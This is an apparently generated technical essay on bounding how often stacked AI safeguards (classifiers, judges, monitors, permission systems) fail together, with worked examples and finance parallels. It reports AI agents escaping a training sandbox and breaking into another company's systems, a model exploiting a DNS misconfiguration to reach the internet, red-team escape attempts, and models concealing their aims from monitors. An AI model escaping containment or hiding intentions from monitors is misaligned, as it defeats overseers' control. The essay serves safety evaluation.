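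| Level | Input classifier's miss rate on what the output classifier misses | Joint failure | Joint failure with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Low | 9.8% | 0.20% | 0.35% |
| Moderate | 18.6% | 0.37% | 0.80% |
| High | 52.5% | 1.05% | 2.55% (impossible) |
| Complete | 100% | 2.00% | 5.00% (impossible) |

Two entries in the last column exceed the Fréchet bound of 2%. The formula allows the second failure to become certain once the first has happened, which is impossible if the second safeguard fails less often than the first. Putting the safeguard that fails less often first avoids the problem. In that order, k is also the joint failure rate's position between the independence product and the upper Fréchet bound, the measure used earlier for Yang's pairs.

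That lets an evaluator compare the handbook's levels with measurements. An analyst chooses a level by judging how close the two tasks are in time and place, whether the same people do both, and how much stress the people are under. Swain and Guttmann set the values largely by judgement. By the same reasoning, an evaluator might give two judges from different vendors low or moderate dependence, a position of 5% or 14%, but GPT-5.5 and Haiku were at 72%. High dependence would be a more realistic starting point for two language models, but Yang's six pairs of judges ranged from 43% to 80%, so even that level would often be too low for an upper bound.

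### Measuring failure rates for each kind of request

Another method divides the inputs to two programs into classes and uses each program's failure rate in each class. It needs no paired results and no assumption about dependence. Peter Popov, Lorenzo Strigini, John May and Silke Kuball describe it in *Estimating Bounds on the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (2003).

The Fréchet bound applies within every class, so the share of requests in a class that get past both safeguards is at most the smaller of the two rates there. If class k makes up a share wₖ of all harmful requests,

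J ≤ w₁ min(p₁₁, p₂₁) + w₂ min(p₁₂, p₂₂) + …,

where p₁ₖ and p₂ₖ are the two safeguards' failure rates in class k. The classifiers that have opposite weaknesses on stories and encoded text show how this works:

| | Stories (half of requests) | Encoded text (half of requests) | Upper bound overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier misses | 8% | 2% | |
| Output classifier misses | 0.5% | 3.5% | |
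| **Smaller rate** | 0.5% | 2% | **1.25%** |
| Output classifier misses, rates swapped | 3.5% | 0.5% | |
| **Smaller rate, rates swapped** | 3.5% | 0.5% | **2%** |

The overall failure rates are 5% and 2% in both cases, but the bound falls only if the safeguard that is better overall is worse in at least one class. With the rates swapped, the output classifier has the lower failure rate in both classes, so averaging the lower rates gives its overall rate of 2% and the bound stays the same. When the bound does fall, it falls by the difference between the two failure rates in the classes where the better safeguard is worse, weighted by those classes' share of requests. Before the swap, that is half of 3.5% − 2%, or 0.75 percentage points.

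The bound of 1.25% is much weaker than the 0.055% that independence within each class would give, but it holds even if the misses within each class are nested. It is also less sensitive to an unexpected class than a claim about the sign is. In the earlier mix, where a few requests in an unfamiliar language turned the dependence positive, the class-by-class bound is 1.74%, still below the output classifier's overall miss rate of 2.48%. If nobody has tested a class, the evaluator has to assume that both safeguards miss all of it and add its whole share to the bound.

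Splitting a class into smaller ones can lower the bound but never raise it. But repeated splitting leaves few requests in each class, which makes the measured failure rates unreliable, and the smaller of two noisy estimates tends to be too low. An evaluator can guard against this by using an upper confidence limit for each rate, adjusted for the number of classes.

An attacker can also change the share of attempts in each class. If they send only the class that favours them most, the upper bound is the smaller of the safeguards' failure rates in that class, which is 2% with opposite weaknesses and 3.5% with the rates swapped. This bound still holds only if the attacker's stories and encoded texts resemble those in the test.

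In a close parallel from finance, Rüschendorf describes models in which analysts know how each risk behaves at every level of a common factor, such as the state of the economy, but not how the risks depend on one another at a given level. This information lowers the upper bound on the total if the factor pushes the risks in opposite directions, and mainly raises the lower bound if the factor pushes them the same way. In an example with two risks, the range between the bounds narrows by 60% to 70% in either case.

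Evaluators can combine this method with others. If testers also find that the output classifier misses at most half of the encoded requests that get past the input classifier, joint failure on encoded text is at most 1%, and the overall bound falls from 1.25% to 0.75%. With more classes and evidence, linear programming can calculate the bound. Berleant and Zhang (2004), in *Bounding the Times to Failure of 2-Component Systems*, divide the possible failure times of two components into intervals and tabulate every combination. The row and column totals are fixed, and a computer finds the largest possible probability that both components fail by a given time. They then extend the method to cases with a known correlation. For safeguards, the cells would be combinations of misses and catches in each class, and each piece of evidence would add a constraint.

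### Limits on variance and partial independence

With more than two layers, an evaluator may know something about the average dependence without knowing how often all the layers fail together. The rate at which they all fail together can't exceed the joint failure rate of any pair, so it can't exceed the average over all pairs. If each layer's failure rate is known, that average depends only on the variance of the number of layers that miss a request.

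For the ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, joint failure is at most 1.9% if the average φ over the pairs is at most 0.1. If the average is at most zero, the bound is 1%, the same as when every pair is negatively dependent. To lower the bound further, the evaluator needs information about larger groups. For example, if every group of three techniques fails together no more often than three independent ones would, joint failure is at most 0.1%.

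Rüschendorf reports how much the same kind of information helps with total losses. For 100 heavy-tailed risks with known separate distributions, the approximate bounds on the 99% Value-at-Risk of the total are as follows:

| Limit on the variance of the total | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 577.6 |
| Variance implied by pairwise correlations of 0.3 | 45.4 | 489.5 |
| Variance implied by pairwise correlations of 0.15 | 46.6 | 366.0 |
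| Variance implied by uncorrelated risks | 49.0 | 129.5 |

Limiting correlations to at most 0.3 lowers the upper bound by 15%, and assuming no correlation lowers it by 78%, while the lower bound barely changes. Limits of 0.3 and 0.15 both allow positive dependence, so they lower the upper bound without assuming that the risks offset one another.

Another example uses yes/no events, which are closer to safeguard failures. A bank has 10,000 loans that each default with probability 4.9%. If nothing is known about dependence, the 95% Value-at-Risk could be as high as 98% of the portfolio, because nearly all the loans might default together in the worst 5% of cases. With the variance implied by a default correlation of 0.0157, the upper bound falls to about 16%. Three standard industry models give about 10%, so a bank that relied on them could still substantially underestimate its Value-at-Risk.

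Limits on the third and fourth moments also lower the upper bound, especially for rare losses. For a corporate portfolio, the upper bound on the 99.5% Value-at-Risk is about 10,120 with no dependence information and 1,709 with a variance limit. A limit on the third moment lowers it to 1,178, and a limit on the fourth lowers it to 990.

Knowing that groups of safeguards fail independently can also lower the upper bound. Suppose the human reviewer in the running example misses 10% of requests, independently of what the two classifiers do together. The joint failure rate is then at most 2% × 10% = 0.2%, even if the classifiers' own failures are nested. Without that information, adding the reviewer left the bound at 2%. Rüschendorf finds that independence between four groups lowers the upper bound by about 30% in an insurance portfolio with eleven risks. Independence is hard to justify for safeguards,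 because a reviewer who sees the classifiers' verdicts first or struggles with the same requests isn't independent of them.

### Testing the assembled system

Testers can also run all the safeguards together on harmful cases and count how many get through. They can calculate an upper bound on the joint failure rate from that count and the number of cases, without knowing the dependence between the layers. The test also covers interactions between layers. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked complete stacks, more requests got through than their separate tests of each layer had predicted.

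The test cases have to represent the stated distribution, and someone has to recognise the harm that every layer missed. OpenAI's recent tests only partly meet these requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new monitoring system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. In the original incident, the break-in came more than 30 hours after the escape.

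The replay shows that the system would have given useful warning of that incident, but one success in one trial excludes only failure rates above 95%. OpenAI also built the system after the incident, so the replay shows little about attacks its designers have not seen.

In a July 2026 post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes a somewhat broader test. It replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had taken misaligned actions, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. Because OpenAI chose tasks on which the model had already misbehaved, the results could be used to estimate a failure rate for similar tasks, but not for ordinary use.

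Attack tests can also lower the upper bound. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to escape its research systems, reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. They look for weaknesses in the complete system, including any that the layers share. An unsuccessful search by strong attackers is better evidence than a long run of ordinary traffic. How much it lowers the upper bound depends on how the test attackers compare with those the system will face, and the number of attempts does not measure that.

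### When one safeguard may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two safeguards fail independently (*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, 2012). Safeguard A is complex and sometimes fails. Safeguard B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain no faults and therefore never fail.

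Let p be the probability that A fails on a random case, and q the probability that B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the two can't fail together. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does. Then

J ≤ pq.

The multiplication is valid because whether B is imperfect depends on its design and does not vary from case to case. Learning that B has a fault somewhere gives no reason to expect a random case to be harder for A. But if B has failed on a particular case, that case may well be hard for A too.

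Suppose a language-model judge misses 8% of the actions that would change a company's main database, and an evaluator gives a 1% probability that the permission system has any flaw that could let one through. The probability that such an action gets past both is then at most 0.08%. This bound is so low because the evaluator thinks a flaw is unlikely. If the permission system does have one, as many as 8% of those actions could get past both.

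Uncertainty about p and q can reintroduce dependence. For example, the developers of both safeguards might work from the same list of databases, which might omit one. Littlewood and Rushby add a third number, the probability of such a shared mistake, and conservatively assume that both safeguards fail if it occurs. If that probability is 0.5%, the bound in the example rises from 0.08% to about 0.58%, so most of the risk comes from the shared mistake.

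The argument assumes that cases arrive in the same way whether or not B is perfect, but an adaptive attacker can violate this assumption. An attacker who discovers a flaw in the permission system will send actions that exploit it, and can choose the ones the judge is most likely to miss. The judge's 8% miss rate no longer applies to those actions. The evaluator would need a failure rate for the judge that holds against such an attacker, or would have to use 100%, which leaves only q as the bound.

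The output classifier in the running example cannot be the possibly perfect safeguard, because it misses 2% of harmful requests and is therefore certainly imperfect. With q = 1, the bound is the input classifier's 5%, which is worse than the Fréchet bound. Even a classifier with no known misses would need an argument that it has none on any input within its scope. Designers of a simple program can sometimes prove from its specification that it never fails, but nobody has a specification of "harmful request" precise enough for such a proof. A learned classifier can still serve as A, which needs only a failure rate.

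Permission systems and network barriers are better candidates for B, although following fixed rules doesn't make them perfect. Business Today reports that in September 2026 a model in training used a mistake in OpenAI's domain-name settings to reach the live internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes. For that configuration of the network barrier, q was 1. Correcting the mistake creates a new configuration, and the evaluator needs a new argument that it has no other mistakes.

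### What developers claim about independence

Developers often describe their safeguards as layered, but layered safeguards need not be independent. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy". *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from OpenAI, describes layers that reduce reliance on any single safeguard, so that if one fails, others help to prevent or limit harm. Both statements can be true when failures are strongly positively dependent, because a second layer only has to catch something that the first misses. The statements do not justify multiplying failure rates, and OpenAI does not use them to do so.

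OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) moves closer to an argument that would need a bound on joint failure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply only to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and says matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

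The guidelines also address whether the list of remaining risks is complete. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the guidelines as far better than current practice but worries about relying on a list of risks. The class-by-class bound has the same weakness, because it leaves out any class missing from the list. thezvi also doubts that following all the guidelines would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

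An evaluator reading such a document should check whether the layers are redundant. In OpenAI's monitoring system, as NDTV Profit describes it, the language-model reviewer sees mainly what the first stage flags, and an investigating agent then examines what the reviewer flags. A problem can therefore go unnoticed if any one stage misses it. If the two classifiers in the running example formed a chain like this, with 5% of unflagged activity going to the second one anyway, between 4.85% and 6.75% of problems would go unnoticed. Two redundant classifiers would miss at most 2%. OpenAI's most advanced training runs skip the first stage and go straight to the reviewer, so the first stage can't cause a problem to be missed there. When bounding joint failure, the whole chain counts as one safeguard alongside alignment and containment.

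Alignment and monitoring also share a weakness, because a model that has learned to conceal its aims may pass the alignment tests and also be harder to monitor. OpenAI notes that monitoring works better when a model writes out an intention to cheat in its reasoning than when it does not. OpenAI relies more heavily on containment during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. This is a sensible response to the shared weakness, but the upper bound during training then depends largely on how well the containment works.
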